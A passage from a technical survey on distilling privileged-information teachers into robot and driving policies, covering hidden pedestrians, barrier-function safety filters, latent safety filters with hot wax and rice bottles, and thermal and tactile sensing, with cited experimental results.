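Engineers who fit a teacher to one set of sensors lose the ability to reuse it with others. An unrestricted teacher can label data for any student, whether it has one camera or five. If someone later adds a thermal camera to the robot, a fitted teacher will keep probing pans that the camera already shows are cold.

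### Which methods can produce a check

Making a teacher easy to copy is not enough to make it careful, since a teacher that grasps every pan with bare fingers is easy to copy. The training method must also favor testing the pan or using the tool over grasping with bare fingers, and methods differ in how they do this.

| Method | What favours caution | Caution seen in experiments | More careful if burns are worse? |
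|---|---|---|---|
| A2D | The trainee's expected reward | Walking around the lake, pressing the button | Yes, with a good estimate of that reward |
| Messikommer and colleagues' penalty | The teacher's reward, minus disagreement | Walking around the maze, turning the camera | Not if the teacher already avoids every burn |
| RAIL | Reward earned without the hidden facts | Turning to look, visiting each corner | Yes |
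| CritiQ | The unchanged teacher's labels | Trying another drawer after a wrong one | No |
| ReTRy | The student's own reward | Searching every drawer | Yes, if the reward counts burns |

Every method that can produce a new check still requires the robot to find that check by chance during training. Turning a camera takes one action, so the robot will find it quickly through random variation. But it could fail to discover a check that takes a long sequence of steps, like the ten-digit code in Poisoned Doors, however useful that check is.

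The simulator must also show the result of a check. A cook might flick water at a pan to see if it's hot, but in a simulator where water doesn't sizzle, this test takes time and reveals nothing. Training would then correctly teach the robot to skip the test, and the robot would also skip it in a kitchen where it works.

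## People and vehicles outside the camera's view

Hiding information from a teacher by hand works well for people and vehicles, because a simulator stores their positions and can calculate which of them a camera would show. Two recent projects tried this, one with a simulated car and one with a small wheeled robot. Their teachers follow fixed rules instead of learning from reward, which matters at blind corners.

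### An expert that reacts to hidden pedestrians

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) uses CARLA, a driving simulator where many student policies learn from a rule-based expert called PDM-Lite. The expert plans a route, adjusts it to avoid fixed obstacles, and sets its speed by predicting whether its car's outline will overlap that of another vehicle or person. It predicts this from the exact positions, speeds and accelerations of nearby vehicles and people, while the student gets camera images and laser-scanner readings.

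Nguyen and colleagues describe two mismatches, one of which is visibility asymmetry, where the expert reacts to road users hidden from the student. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian behind a van, the recording shows a car braking in front of an empty road, which they label an "unexplained stop" on their conference poster.

Uncertainty asymmetry means that the expert knows exactly how others are moving, while the student can only guess their speed. Because of this knowledge, the expert leaves thin margins. If it calculates that a pedestrian will clear the lane just before the car arrives, it does not brake. A student that copies this learns to keep driving towards people who are still in the lane. The teacher that passed 2 cm from a hot pan also left too thin a margin because it had exact information.

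### Making the expert drive by what the camera shows

To reduce both mismatches, Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the rules for the expert's speed and called the new expert LEAD. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for LEAD*, give the details:

- The expert ignores road users outside the student's camera view. It stops for a moving pedestrian once enough pixels show them, without first predicting a collision.
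- It obeys only the traffic lights that the camera shows. The student is not told the speed limit, so the expert also keeps to the speed of nearby traffic when that is lower.
- It drives more slowly at night and in rain or fog.
- When it turns across oncoming traffic without a protected signal, it doubles the length, width and height of the boxes it uses to check for collisions.
- It stops completely for an emergency vehicle as soon as the sensors show one clearly. PDM-Lite often just slowed slightly until the vehicle had passed.

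LEAD also slows down at junctions with a blocked view and beside dense rows of parked cars, whether or not anyone is hidden there. For each camera it calculates a score:

score = (q / d_max) × (points kept / all points)

Here q is roughly how far the camera can see, d_max is the maximum distance, and the fraction is the share of measured points that pass a filter for height, distance and type of object. The score falls when something blocks the view. Because the score depends on what the camera shows, the student can learn to slow down in the same places.

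The expert slows for poor visibility by at most 1.75 metres per second (6.3 km/h) in total, so where the limit is 30 km/h, it still reaches at least 23.7 km/h.

### What the student gained

Nguyen and colleagues trained the same student on the same amount of data from each expert. Their main measure, the driving score, is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 35.

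| Driving score | Longest6 v2 (36 routes of about 2 km) | Bench2Drive (220 routes of about 150 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Student of PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Student of LEAD | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| PDM-Lite itself | 73 | 97.0 |
| LEAD itself | 73 | 96.8 |

The student's score on the long routes rose by half. Each student's score is an average over three training runs, and the gain is much larger than the variation between runs. The gain is probably larger on long routes because they give a student more chances to commit infractions, each of which multiplies the score by a factor below one.

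The new expert scored about the same as PDM-Lite, so changing a teacher does not necessarily make it worse at the task. It drove differently, though, completing 93% of the distance on the long routes, compared with 100% for PDM-Lite. It must therefore have had fewer or lighter infractions to reach a similar score.

These results don't show which change helped. *Supplementary Material for LEAD* adds one group of changes at a time in its ablation tables, and it treats everything done to align the expert's information with the student's as a single group. The 11.5-point gain could come mostly from ignoring hidden pedestrians, from the doubled boxes or from slowing at blind junctions. The supplement lists other settings that differ between the experts. For example, the top speed in urban junctions fell from 64 to 25 km/h, and the minimum distance from bicycles rose from 1 to 6 metres. If the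 expert already had these settings when it recorded the data for this comparison, they contributed to the gain too.

Later changes to the student's route instructions, sensors and training data raised its score on the long routes to 62, so the expert accounts for less than a third of the total improvement. The score also combines all kinds of infractions, and a collision with someone who stepped out from behind a van counts the same as one with someone who was visible all along.

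### How a barrier function limits a robot

The wheeled-robot project distilled a safety filter, a component that replaces a policy's proposed action if the action is judged unsafe and otherwise lets it through. The teacher filter was built on a control barrier function.

A barrier function is a number h, calculated from the state, that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For a robot driving towards a wall, h could be the distance to the wall minus half a metre. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

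rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. The value of h may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If the robot drives straight at the wall at speed v, then h shrinks at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres from the wall, at 0.5 when it is 1 metre away, and at 0.1 when it is 60 cm away. Under this rule h is always at least its starting value times e^(−αt), so it never reaches zero.

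Moving people also change h, whatever the robot does. If someone walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, h shrinks at a rate of v + 1, so at a distance of 2.5 metres the robot's speed limit drops from 2 metres per second to 1. In general the rate of change has two parts:

rate of change of h = L_f h + L_g h × u

The first part, L_f h, is the change that would happen with no command, and the second is the change caused by the command u. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

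minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to L_f h + L_g h × u ≥ −α × h for every obstacle

It picks the safe command closest to the one the policy proposed. If the speed limit is 1 metre per second, a proposed speed of 0.8 passes unchanged and 1.5 becomes 1.

A barrier function keeps the robot safe only if some allowed command satisfies the condition and the inputs to h are correct. A person missing from the list of obstacles has no barrier, so the filter lets the robot take a blind corner at full speed. If the person then appears one metre away, it may be too late for any command to prevent a collision.

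### Copying the filter into a camera-only network

In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a student to do the filter's job from three recent camera frames, the robot's speed and the proposed command. They rebuilt three real places in simulation (an outdoor area, a lobby and a library) and added a moving person to each.

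Their teacher's barrier for the person uses relative velocity:

h = v_x + λ × v_y² + μ

Here v_x is negative when the robot and the person are approaching each other, v_y is the sideways part of their relative motion, and λ and μ are positive numbers that depend on the distance between the robot and the person. A fast approach lowers h, and passing to one side raises it.

The simulator could give the teacher everyone's exact position and velocity, but Yoo and colleagues restricted what the teacher uses. Its calculation includes a person only if they were in the camera's field of view in at least one of the student's three frames. It then uses their velocity from when they were in view and assumes they kept walking the same way. For fixed obstacles, it uses only the nearest surface in each direction the camera covers.

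Yoo and colleagues define this restriction by field of view and do not mention checking whether anything blocks the view. A person behind a bookshelf straight ahead may therefore count as seen, and some of the teacher's corrections would then depend on someone the student could not see.

The person may have sped up or turned since the last sighting, so the teacher subtracts a margin from the barrier:

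corrected h = h − β × σ_h

where σ_h is the uncertainty in h that comes from the person's uncertain velocity, and β sets how cautious the filter is. Suppose a person is walking straight towards the robot, and at this distance the barrier allows them to approach each other at 1.5 metres per second. If the estimated approach speed is 1.2, then h is 0.3 and the robot may continue. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2 and β is 2, the margin is 0.4. The corrected value is then −0.1, and the robot has to slow down.

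Yoo and colleagues assume more error along the person's direction of travel than across it, because pedestrians change speed more often than they swerve. They keep the assumed error fixed so that the robot does not become too cautious when someone stays out of view. They describe the result as a margin that does not guarantee any particular probability of safety.

The filter rarely needs to intervene, so a student could get a low imitation loss by passing nearly every command through. To prevent this, Yoo and colleagues made two additions to the training. The student had to predict from the images whether a person was in the field of view, and the teacher labeled many alternative commands for each recorded moment. These labels expanded the data for each place from about 1.5 million examples to 12 million and taught the student the boundary between safe and unsafe commands.

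They discarded moments when the optimisation found no solution. These probably include some of the most dangerous moments, when somebody appeared too close for any command to satisfy the barrier constraint.

### How much of the protection the student kept

Yoo and colleagues tested the filters with three navigation policies in each of the three places, with 100 runs per combination. The figures are averages over all nine combinations.

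| Share of simulated runs | No filter | Teacher | Student | Teacher, no margin | Student, no margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 53.0% | 91.5% | 86.1% | 87.4% | 82.8% |
| Hit a person | 21.6% | 7.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% | 15.3% |
| Hit something fixed | 25.4% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Ran out of time | 4.1% | 14.7% | 12.1% | 12.8% | 9.2% |
| Reached the goal | 48.9% | 76.8% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 73.6% |

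The student kept about 86% of the teacher's improvement in collision-free runs. The velocity margin carried over almost completely, preventing collisions with people in 4.8% of the teacher's runs and 4.5% of the student's. This precaution depends on movement that the student can also observe, so the student had little hidden information to average over.

Two earlier kinds of visual barrier filter did worse, even though Yoo and colleagues gave them the person's true position during the test. Averaged over the same combinations, they avoided collisions in 73% and 66% of runs. Both were designed for static scenes, and neither accounts for the person's velocity.

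The same student filters also worked on a real robot, in 180 episodes with five people who did not appear in the training data. In the 90 episodes without a filter, the robot hit a person 29 times and something fixed 22 times. In the 90 with one, it hit a person 10 times and something fixed 9 times, but timeouts rose from 2 to 9. Each student had trained on a simulated copy of the place where it was tested, so the results do not show how well it would work in an unfamiliar building.

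Yoo and colleagues did not test a teacher that could use everyone's position, so we can't tell from their results how much the restriction helped. An unrestricted teacher would probably hit fewer people but be harder for a student to copy. Nobody has measured this trade-off for the filter.

### What happens at a blind corner

Removing unseen people from a teacher's input makes its actions easier to copy, but it also removes the teacher's reason to be careful where people might be hidden. A teacher that learns from reward could regain this caution by colliding with them during training, much as a RAIL teacher would learn from burns, but a rule-based teacher would not learn from these collisions.

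Suppose a car drives past parked vans at 30 km/h, and a child steps out from behind one van in fifty, 7 metres ahead of the car. After a delay of half a second, the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and hits the child at about 18 km/h. Where the limit is 30 km/h, LEAD slows to no less than 23.7 km/h for poor visibility. From that speed, the car would stop a metre short of the child.

| Teacher | Speed if nobody is hidden | Speed if a child is hidden | Student's speed | Student's speed on impact |
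|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows where everyone is | 30 km/h | 23.7 km/h | 29.9 km/h | 17 km/h |
| Unseen people deleted | 30 km/h | 30 km/h | 30 km/h | 18 km/h |
| Slows beside every van | 23.7 km/h | 23.7 km/h | 23.7 km/h | Stops in time |

(The students minimise squared error, so each drives at its teacher's average speed.)

In this example the deletion makes the student slightly less safe. It removes the unexplained stops, which may well improve the student's driving elsewhere, but the student must then rely on braking after the child appears, which works only if there is enough time. *OnCue* (2026) tested a simple rule-based planner with hidden road users removed from its input. When the planner had half a second to avoid a pedestrian, it collided in all 16 tests. With 1.5 seconds or more, it collided in at most 20% of tests.

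A teacher can also calculate a safe speed from the road it can see. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a planner for a car approaching the crest of a hill, where a stationary vehicle may be just out of view. The planner keeps full braking as a fallback so that the car can stop if one appears. Given the braking figures above, a car that can see 7 metres ahead could stop in time from up to 26 km/h.

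A barrier filter could do something similar by adding an imaginary person just beyond the edge of the visible floor. The student can see that edge, so it could copy the resulting caution. But a library has a blind corner at the end of every bookshelf, and a robot that slowed for each one would probably run out of time more often.

### Training a model to slow down before anyone appears

In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used a teacher with this kind of caution to train driving models. They rebuilt real street scenes from driving logs and inserted a parked vehicle with a pedestrian who walks out from behind it. Each scene had a paired control with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian.

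The rule-based expert slows to 4 metres per second (about 14 km/h) before reaching the parked vehicle in both versions. If a pedestrian appears, it waits half a second and then brakes. In the hardest tests, the pedestrian appears 4.4 metres ahead, or 1.1 seconds away at that speed, and the car can stop a metre short by braking at 5.7 metres per second squared. At 30 km/h, a car would cover 4.2 of those 4.4 metres during the half-second delay.

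Luo and colleagues trained two VLAs, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, for five rounds. After each round they generated more scenes of the kinds in which the model still failed. They then tested the models on 200 unseen pairs of scenes, scoring the planned paths on scales from 0 to 1.

| | AutoVLA, before | AutoVLA, after | ReCogDrive, before | ReCogDrive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the pedestrian | 0.261 | 0.579 | 0.390 | 0.765 |
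| Slows before the parked vehicle | 0.100 | 0.575 | 0.297 | 0.631 |
| Brakes harder once the pedestrian appears | 0.090 | 0.115 | 0.045 | 0.185 |
| Brakes unnecessarily when nobody is there | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Both models learned the precaution much better than the reaction. This weakens the case for a method that deletes unseen people and relies on the student to react when they appear. Braking for a visible pedestrian requires no hidden information, so a student could in principle copy it exactly, but these students mostly didn't. One possible reason is that Luo and colleagues kept the image-processing parts of both models fixed during training.

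The controls were essential because ReCogDrive braked indiscriminately without them. When Luo and colleagues left them out of training, its score for avoiding the pedestrian after three rounds rose from 0.751 to 0.944, but its score for making progress past a parked vehicle with nobody behind it fell from 0.669 to 0.224.

The image labels probably explain this. Each image is paired with the path that the expert drives over the next few seconds, so an image from just before the pedestrian appears can come with a path that stops for them, while the identical image in the control comes with a path that continues. The expert's speed at that moment is the same in both, but the label contains privileged information about what happens next. Without the controls, nearly every parked vehicle in the inserted scenes is paired with a path that stops.

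After this training, AutoVLA planned better paths but hit the pedestrian more often when it controlled the simulated car, in 75% of runs compared with 36% before. Two more rounds of training, in which the model drove and received images from wherever it ended up, reduced this to 12%. ReCogDrive hit the pedestrian in 44% of runs before this training, 10% after it and 5% after the two further rounds.

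Luo and colleagues also tested ReCogDrive in a real car on a closed track with a pedestrian dummy. The original model passed safely in one of five trials. The version trained for five rounds did so in four of five, and the version with two extra rounds in two of five. The five-round version was driving at a median of 2.87 metres per second when the dummy appeared, compared with 3.98 for the original.

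This may not have been precaution. In the median control trial, the same version never slowed below 3.91 metres per second, although the road should have looked the same in both kinds of trial until the dummy appeared. The difference may be chance, since there were only five trials of each kind, or something about the dummy may have been visible early.

### How much to slow down

Luo and colleagues' expert slows to the same speed beside every parked vehicle it treats as a hazard, however likely a pedestrian is to appear. A teacher could instead weigh that likelihood against the delay. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each second lost and 1,000 points for a collision. In the example with the vans, slowing from 30 to 23.7 km/h over 20 metres loses 0.64 points, so it is worthwhile if a child steps out at more than about one van in 1,600. If the collision penalty is 100,000 points, the threshold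 drops to about one in 160,000. The severity of a collision therefore affects the teacher's speed at every van, and the student can copy that speed. A2D can in principle learn such a speed from the student's expected reward, while a rule-based teacher needs engineers to estimate how likely a pedestrian is to appear.

The chance also depends on the surroundings. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo self-driving car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), recorded other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and Waymo reported minor injuries. In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Waymo said the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

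According to EVMagz (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough given the children, crossing guards and double-parked vehicles. A camera can capture cues like these before a hidden child appears, so a student policy could learn to slow down for them if its teacher did.

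## Heat and hidden contents

A row of double-parked cars near a school is visible to a colour camera, but wax at 75 °C can look just like wax at 65 °C, and an opaque bottle looks the same full or empty. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, first posted in October 2025, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy tested a real robot arm on both problems. They trained a world model, a learned predictor of what follows an action, and gave some versions of it extra sensors. Although the robot did not copy a teacher policy, the experiments still bear on distillation, because in some of them the training data contained temperature information that the deployed robot lacked.

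Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways a camera can fall short. In an estimation gap, its images don't show whether the safety limit is exceeded right now, as with the hot wax. In a prediction gap, the harm is visible once it happens, but the robot cannot predict it. For example, a camera can see rice on a table, but images taken before the pour don't show whether the bottle holds any.

### Latent safety filters

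A world model's encoder compresses the latest image and the recent past into a list of numbers called the latent state. A second network predicts how that state changes after each action. A decoder turns the state back into an image so that the prediction can be compared during training with what the camera recorded. For safety, engineers add a classifier that labels each latent state as safe or failed.

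Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter on such a model to stop a robot from spilling the contents of a bag. A latent safety filter like this suits harms that nobody can easily write down as a formula. It calculates

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

where z is the latent state, z′ is the state that follows action a, and ℓ(z) is the classifier's output, positive for safe states and negative for failed ones. V is therefore the smallest safety margin the robot will ever have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. A negative V means that the robot will fail whatever it does, as Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) explain in *AnySafe*.

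Suppose the limit for the wax is 72 °C and ℓ is the number of degrees left before the wax reaches it. The hot pan warms the wax by another 2 °C after the robot lifts the pan, so V is ℓ − 2. At 69 °C, ℓ is 3 and V is 1. At 71 °C, ℓ is still 1, but V is −1, so the wax will pass the limit even if the robot lifts the pan immediately.

Reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions produces an estimate of V and a fallback policy that takes the safest available actions. On the robot, the filter predicts the state that a proposed action would lead to. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses the action instead.

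People usually label the failures by looking at the images. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) adapts V into a barrier function and explicitly assumes that the observation alone is enough to identify a failure, but this assumption does not hold for hot wax.

### A pan of wax on a hot plate

In the first experiment, the arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate and could only move it up or down. The wax was not to exceed 72 °C (77 °C in one version of the paper). Kim and colleagues labelled failures automatically using an infrared camera on the wrist, so even the colour-only filter was trained on labels that could not have come from its own camera. They recorded 180 runs under human remote control and trained on 140 of them. In the tests, a simple policy kept the pan on the plate, so the wax overheated unless the filter intervened. Each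 filter was tested in 20 trials.

| | Colour only | Colour, but trained to reconstruct infrared | Colour and infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot lifted the pan | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of alarms that were real | 44% | 57% | 99% |

The second row comes from Kim and colleagues' counts of right and wrong classifications on recorded runs, after five frames of history. All three classifiers caught nearly every overheated moment, so the colour-only filter did not fail by missing the danger. In the live trials it intervened at an average infrared brightness of 0.59, below the limit of 0.75, but its fallback policy then usually left the pan on the heat.

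The reason was in the world model's predictions. When Kim and colleagues had the colour-only model predict the result of lifting, it correctly predicted an image of a rising pan, but its classifier labelled that result a failure. A fallback policy that learns from such predictions gets no training signal in favour of lifting.

The effect also appeared in a simulation that controlled exactly what each camera showed. A small vehicle starts stationary on a hot plate and has to drive off before it overheats. The infrared image shows its heat at every moment, while the colour image shows a burn only after the vehicle has left the plate. With both images, the fallback policy accelerates away. With colour alone, it avoids visible failures by staying on the plate, so the vehicle burns. A kitchen robot with the same flaw might keep the oven door shut so that its camera never shows burnt food.

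### How 87% accuracy hid the problem

An engineer who had checked the colour camera's accuracy beforehand would probably have approved it. A simple classifier was right 87% of the time with colour images and 97% with infrared. The difference in mutual information was much clearer, at 0.22 for colour and 0.80 for infrared.

Mutual information is the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about something else:

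I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here X is the observation and Y is the label, safe or unsafe. H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) when one of the labels has probability p. It is zero when the label is certain and largest when both labels are equally likely. H(Y | X) is the average entropy that remains after the observation. Kim and colleagues divide the difference, H(Y) − H(Y | X), by H(Y) to get the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes.

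The earlier example of steam shows how accuracy can mislead. One pan in five is hot, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. Checking for steam reduces this to 0.57 bits on average, removing about 21% of the uncertainty. A robot that calls a pan hot exactly when it steams is right 86% of the time. These figures are almost the same as the colour camera's. But calling every pan cold would be right 80% of the time, and the robot that relies on steam would still pick up the half of the hot pans that give off none.

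Exact mutual information is hard to compute for images. Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the encoder's output and used its average cross-entropy loss in place of H(Y | X). No classifier's expected loss can be lower than the true value, so the method gives a lower bound, and a low score may mean only that the encoder lost something the image contained. The real-robot estimate also rests on just four test runs. In the simulation, which had 400, the scores were 0.18 and 0.91, which makes the real-robot gap easier to believe. (The decodability error asks a similar question about the whole state, while this measure concerns only the safety label.)

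### Reconstructing the missing infrared image

The filter in the middle column of the wax results is the closest to distillation. It received only colour images, but its decoder was trained to produce the infrared image as well. An infrared image carries far more detail than a safe-or-unsafe label, and from it the world model could learn that wax warms on the plate and cools when taken off. Rapid Motor Adaptation trains its adaptation module in a similar way, but it needs exact values from a simulator, whereas infrared images can come from a real camera.

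Reconstruction added no information to the colour images, whose mutual information with the label stayed low, at 0.15. The robot nevertheless lifted the pan every time. Lifting is the right response at any dangerous temperature, so the robot can choose it without knowing how hot the wax is, but it needs the temperature to time the lift. The filter with an infrared camera intervened just before the limit, while the reconstructing filter intervened generally earlier and at much more variable temperatures.

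Infrared during training therefore restored the right response but not the ability to tell when the wax needed it, and the robot compensated with unnecessary interventions. These had no downside in the trials because the robot's only task was to hold the pan. A robot that took dinner off the stove at unpredictable moments would quickly annoy its owner, who might then switch the filter off.

### A bottle that may hold rice

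The second experiment measured that loss. A learned policy tipped an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. One filter had only camera images, while the other also had a touch sensor, which could detect the difference in weight.

The policy proposed about a second of movement at a time. The world model predicted the frames that would follow, and a classifier estimated the probability that each one showed a spill. If the highest probability was below a threshold, the arm carried out the first half of the movement and the policy proposed the next movement. Otherwise the arm held still.

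Kim and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that turns a chosen error rate into a cut-off:

1. Collect recordings of pours that ended in a spill, and keep them out of training.
2. For each one, run the world model on the movement that caused the spill and note the highest spill probability it predicts.
3. Choose the share of spills that the filter may miss. Kim and colleagues chose 12%.
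4. Sort the probabilities from step 2 and set the threshold so that no more than this share of spills should fall below it.
5. On the robot, stop every movement whose predicted probability reaches the threshold.

The calibration set contained 50 recordings. If all 50 were spills, the threshold is the sixth-lowest probability. A new spill of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of falling below the threshold is at most 6 in 51, or 11.8%.

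The threshold was 0.24 with touch and 0.02 without it. The camera-only model gave some real spills a probability of about 2%, so its filter had to raise an alarm even at a 2% risk.

| Bottles the filter allowed to pour | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14% | 14% |
| Empty | 18% | 60% |

Both filters missed slightly more than the target 12% of spills. This is consistent with the method's guarantee, which is an average over many possible sets of calibration recordings, so the miss rate for any one set can be a little higher.

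With the camera alone, the robot poured from full and empty bottles almost equally often. If the images are identical, a filter that stops 86% of full bottles will also stop about 86% of empty ones, and changing the threshold would change both figures together. Touch let the filter treat full and empty bottles differently, although it still stopped 40% of the bottles that were safe to tip.

### Where the guarantee stops

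The calculation assumes that the new spill comes from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones, a condition called exchangeability. A threshold calibrated on rice is not guaranteed to hold for a jug of oil, or for a policy that tips bottles faster.

It also counts every spill equally, whether of rice or bleach. Engineers can choose a lower miss rate for bleach, but they then need more accidents to calibrate on, at least 99 for a rate of 1% and 999 for a rate of 0.1%. Nobody can collect a thousand real burns, so recordings of the worst harms would have to come from simulation, where accidents may not resemble real ones.

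An overall guarantee can also conceal a hazard that the filter cannot detect. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, steered a simulated ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. They calibrated each filter to accept 2% of dangerous actions. One filter, which used the latent state of the world model that planned the ball's route, met this target overall but accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block.

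The camera images showed the block clearly, but the encoder discarded that information. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter never distinguished one scene from the other. Mootz and colleagues trained a separate encoder only to predict danger, and it retained the information about the block. Its filter accepted 3% of the block hazards and refused 16% of safe actions, compared with 30% for the first filter. The ball reached 72% of its reachable goals, up from 39%.

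This gives engineers a cheaper option to try before buying a sensor. However, Mootz and colleagues prove that a new encoder can recover only what the observation contains. It might detect a block that another encoder missed, but not the rice in an opaque bottle.

They also quantify the effect of missing information. They group actions that look similar to the filter and define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose group contains at least one dangerous action. A filter that makes one decision per group and allows no dangerous actions must refuse at least that share of safe actions. For bottles that look and move identically, the overlap is 100%, so a camera-only filter that never allowed a spill would have to stop every empty bottle.

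### Fitting an infrared camera

The direct remedy is to leave the sensor on the robot. Su, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HEARTH* with a set-up very close to distillation. In simulation, a scripted expert that knew which object was which picked up either the hot or the room-temperature cup from an identical-looking pair, or either the iced or the room-temperature can from another. Two copies of the same VLA learned from its demonstrations, one with an extra thermal image. The copy with the thermal image succeeded in 75% of 40 trials and the other in 35%.

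In the failures that Su and colleagues inspected, the robot went for the right object but ran out of time to grasp or release it. A robot that handled objects equally well but guessed which of the two objects to pick would succeed 37.5% of the time, very close to the colour-only copy's success rate. The thermal image apparently removed the imitation gap, leaving only failures in handling the objects.

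Real robots have made similar gains. In *Safe-Night VLA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to pick the hot or the cold one of two identical water bottles, at about 60 °C and 20 °C. It succeeded in 32% of 50 trials with a colour camera and 78% with a low-cost thermal camera added. For a warm chicken wing under half a centimetre of cat litter, success rose from 14% to 60%.

The robot still needed its colour camera when it had a thermal one. When Yu and colleagues darkened the colour image and left the thermal image unchanged, success with the bottles fell from 78% to 10%. A depth camera raised it to 56%, which suggests that the robot had relied on the colour image to guide its arm.

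An extra sensor can also make a robot worse at its other work. In *Thermo-VLA*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a humanoid robot a thermal camera and fed its output to a standard VLA as an extra image. In two tasks where temperature was irrelevant, success fell from 93% to 85% and from 84% to 71%. In another task, the robot had to remove the cage of a simulated dead mouse, which had no body heat. It succeeded in 55% of trials and sometimes chose the warm mouse instead, which stood out more in the thermal image.

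Chen and colleagues' own method splits the thermal image into one view of areas colder than the background and one of warmer areas, then weights the two according to the instruction. The robot removed the right cage in all 20 trials with this method. It averaged 86% over the four tasks that depended on temperature, compared with 68% for the standard model.

These tests measured whether a robot could find an object by its temperature, not whether it would take care around a hot object when nobody had mentioned heat. Su and colleagues leave the task of grasping a hot wok by its cooler handle to future work. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the human who reset the objects wore insulating gloves, but the robot risked nothing by touching the objects.

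### What infrared misses

A thermal camera measures the radiation that leaves a surface, and shiny metal radiates little. Suppose a polished steel pan at 200 °C gives off a tenth of the infrared that a perfect emitter would, and otherwise reflects a room at 20 °C. An uncorrected camera would show the pan at about 50 °C. Su and colleagues' data have no correction for low emission or for reflections. Their simulated objects also stay at the same temperature throughout a run, so a robot trained on them never sees a pan cool.

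Other hazards give too little thermal contrast. Yu and colleagues' robot had more trouble with the cold bottle in dim conditions because the bottle was close to the temperature of its surroundings. Ordinary glass also blocks most of the infrared that thermal cameras detect. This helped their robot ignore reflections in a mirror, but it means that a thermal camera pointed at a glass lid measures the temperature of the lid, not of the soup beneath it.

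### Touch, sound and ultrasound

Robots need other sensors to detect hidden contents. In *PanoTac*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a soft fingertip that measures pressure and sideways force and costs under $50, excluding its electronics. In one task, a robot used a bottle's weight to check whether it held salt before deciding to pour. Across this task and two others, preparing test tubes and scooping grain, the success rate was 91.7% with the fingertips and 45.0% with vision alone. Wang and colleagues argue that engineers should measure a quantity directly, instead of reconstructing it, whenever affordable hardware can measure it. The wax experiment supports this argument, since the robot could not determine when to lift from reconstruction.

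Each of the available methods reveals a different part of what a container holds:

| Method | What it can reveal | What the robot must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Fingertip in *PanoTac* | Whether a bottle is full or empty | Grasp the bottle and feel its weight |
| *Learning tactile perception from high-bandwidth single-point sensing* (2026) | Whether a box is empty or holds a few plastic or metal parts | Pick up the box and shake it |
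| *UltraTac* (2025) | Whether a container holds air, water or oil | Touch it with an ultrasonic fingertip |
| *Learning to See Inside Opaque Liquid Containers using Speckle Vibrometry* (2025) | How full a sealed container is | Nothing, as sound makes the container vibrate and the system measures this remotely |

Touch can also guide a pour that has already begun. In *AnyTouch* (2025), a robot must pour 60 grams of beads out of a cylinder that holds 100 grams, using only touch to judge when to stop.

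The last column of the table matters for safety. Shaking an open bottle of bleach is dangerous, unlike shaking a box of metal nuts. A fingertip that has to touch a pan to measure its temperature risks the burn it should prevent, unless it can withstand the heat. None of these methods identifies an arbitrary liquid. Household bleach is mostly water, so ultrasound would probably do no better than weight at distinguishing it from water.

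### A sensor that is right most of the time

An imperfect sensor also leaves some of the averaging problem in place. In the earlier example, one pan in ten is hot and a burn carries a 20-point penalty. Suppose a thermal camera never mistakes a cold pan for a hot one but misses one hot pan in five, perhaps because those pans are shiny.

When this camera reads "cold", the pan is still hot 2.2% of the time. That is just above the 1.9% at which the tool becomes the better choice, so the best policy uses the tool on every pan, whatever the camera reads. A student trained to copy a teacher who knows which pans are hot uses bare fingers on 97.8% of the pans that read "cold". It touches a hot pan in about 2% of trials, down from 9% without the camera, and averages 0.55 points, less than the 0.6 it would earn by always using the tool. If the camera missed only one hot pan in ten, bare fingers would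 be the right choice after a "cold" reading, and the same student would average about 0.75. But if the penalty for a burn were 2,000 points, even that camera would miss far too many hot pans for bare fingers to be the right choice, and the student would still use them on pans that read "cold".

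## Letting the student learn from harm in simulation

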